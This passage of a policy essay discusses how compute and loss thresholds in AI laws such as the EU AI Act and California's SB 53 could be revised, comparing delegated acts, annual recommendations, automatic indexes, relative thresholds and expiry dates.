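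But GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining loss despite being almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A threshold just below GPT-4's loss would have missed GPT-5.2. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, so regulators now have loss records from two companies.

Developers could also manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would look incapable. An auditor would spot this trick, but might miss subtler ones or be unsure whether an unusual training method was a trick.

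Larsen and colleagues raise another problem with revising a limit. While developers waited to cross it, they would keep discovering better methods that they could not fully use, so relaxing the limit could make capabilities jump. Larsen and colleagues still support the idea, but would prefer to restrict the build-up of unused methods as well. Relaxing the limit in small steps would also help, since developers could use only part of their backlog each time.

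### Who may change the number, and how quickly

| Method | Speed | Predictability for developers | Risk of capture by industry | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Months | Fair, with notice | Lobbying of the Commission | Already in the AI Act |
| Annual recommendation to legislators | A year or more | Good until they act | Lobbying of the department and then of legislators | New statute each time |
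| Regulation by a state official | Months | Fair, with notice | Pressure on one office | Legislature must grant the power |
| Automatic index | Immediate | Very good | Mainly when lawmakers choose the formula | In the original statute |
| Relative threshold | Immediate | Poor unless someone publishes the number | A company can shift it with one large run | In the original statute |
| Expiry date | Depends on the replacement | Good, then poor near the date | Whoever gains from a lapse can block renewal | In the original statute |

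The European Commission has the strongest existing power to revise a threshold. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets it change the thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and mentions gains in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, as the Center for Data Innovation points out. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Including preparation, a change could easily take most of a year, during which the largest training runs might grow severalfold. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have changed the 10^25 threshold, although Erben and colleagues had advised it to move to 10^26.

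The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a model can stop qualifying as others overtake it, without any amendment to the Act. But the Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has these capabilities. That presumption doesn't weaken with time, so the developer of an ageing model still has to rebut it.

California's process is slower. The Department of Technology's first annual recommendation is due by January 1, 2027, and as of August 2026 the state's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none filed. The department accepted public comments until June 1, six months before McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's models, but it must still assess recent evidence and so could take the disclosure into account.

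Legislators then have to pass a bill. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, 19 months after the comments closed. If the trends continued, the largest training runs would have grown about 13-fold by then, and the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen nearly sixfold, even at the older rate of threefold a year. Legislators can make a bill take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote.

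An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change the definition by regulation. That would have been quicker, but the Attorney General also enforces the law, so one elected official would have decided both whom it covered and whom to sue. A technical agency would be a better choice. The Legislature could limit the agency's discretion by setting a range, such as 10^25 to 10^26, and requiring it to publish its reasons and count the models each option would add or remove.

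California's department must also consider federal thresholds and align its recommendation with a federal definition where doing so is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress adopted Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 and left SB 53 in force, the department would probably have to recommend a similar one.

An automatic index would avoid the delay. Congress ties the dollar threshold for merger notifications to economic output. Lawmakers could similarly index AI thresholds based on revenue and research spending, because governments already publish suitable statistics. Indexing compute is much riskier. To limit the number of covered models, lawmakers could raise 10^26 in line with the largest training runs. Epoch AI's interval of four- to sixfold annual growth would put the threshold between 6 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^28 after three years, a tolerable difference of about 3.4 times. To keep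 dangerous models covered, lawmakers could instead lower the threshold to follow efficiency. That index would hardly work, because Ho's interval would put the threshold between 1.3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^20 after three years, a difference of more than 15,000 times.

A relative threshold, such as one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, rises as that run grows, so lawmakers don't need to forecast growth. But developers would need to know the size of the largest run, which may be secret. If the largest run is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, but if another developer has secretly reached 10^27, it is 10^26. The developer of a model trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP could not tell whether the law applied. A regulator could solve this by collecting confidential compute totals and publishing a threshold every six months. It should also keep existing models covered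 until it has reviewed them, or a company could remove its older models from the law's scope by training a much larger one.

Expiry dates force lawmakers to reconsider a number, though they may simply renew it. The Voting Rights Act of 1965, for example, required some states and counties to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. Congress chose them by a formula based mainly on whether they had used literacy tests or similar devices and whether fewer than half of their voting-age residents had registered or voted in 1964. It later added data from 1968 and 1972. In 2006, Congress renewed the provision for another 25 years without updating the data. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula by five votes to four because it no longer reflected current conditions, and Congress has not replaced it.

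If an AI threshold expired in the same way, covered companies could escape their duties by persuading legislators to do nothing. Lawmakers could prevent this by writing in a default, such as a threshold that falls to 10^25 after two years unless the legislature or an agency completes a review and chooses another number. Companies that wanted a higher threshold would then have a reason to support the review and supply evidence for it.
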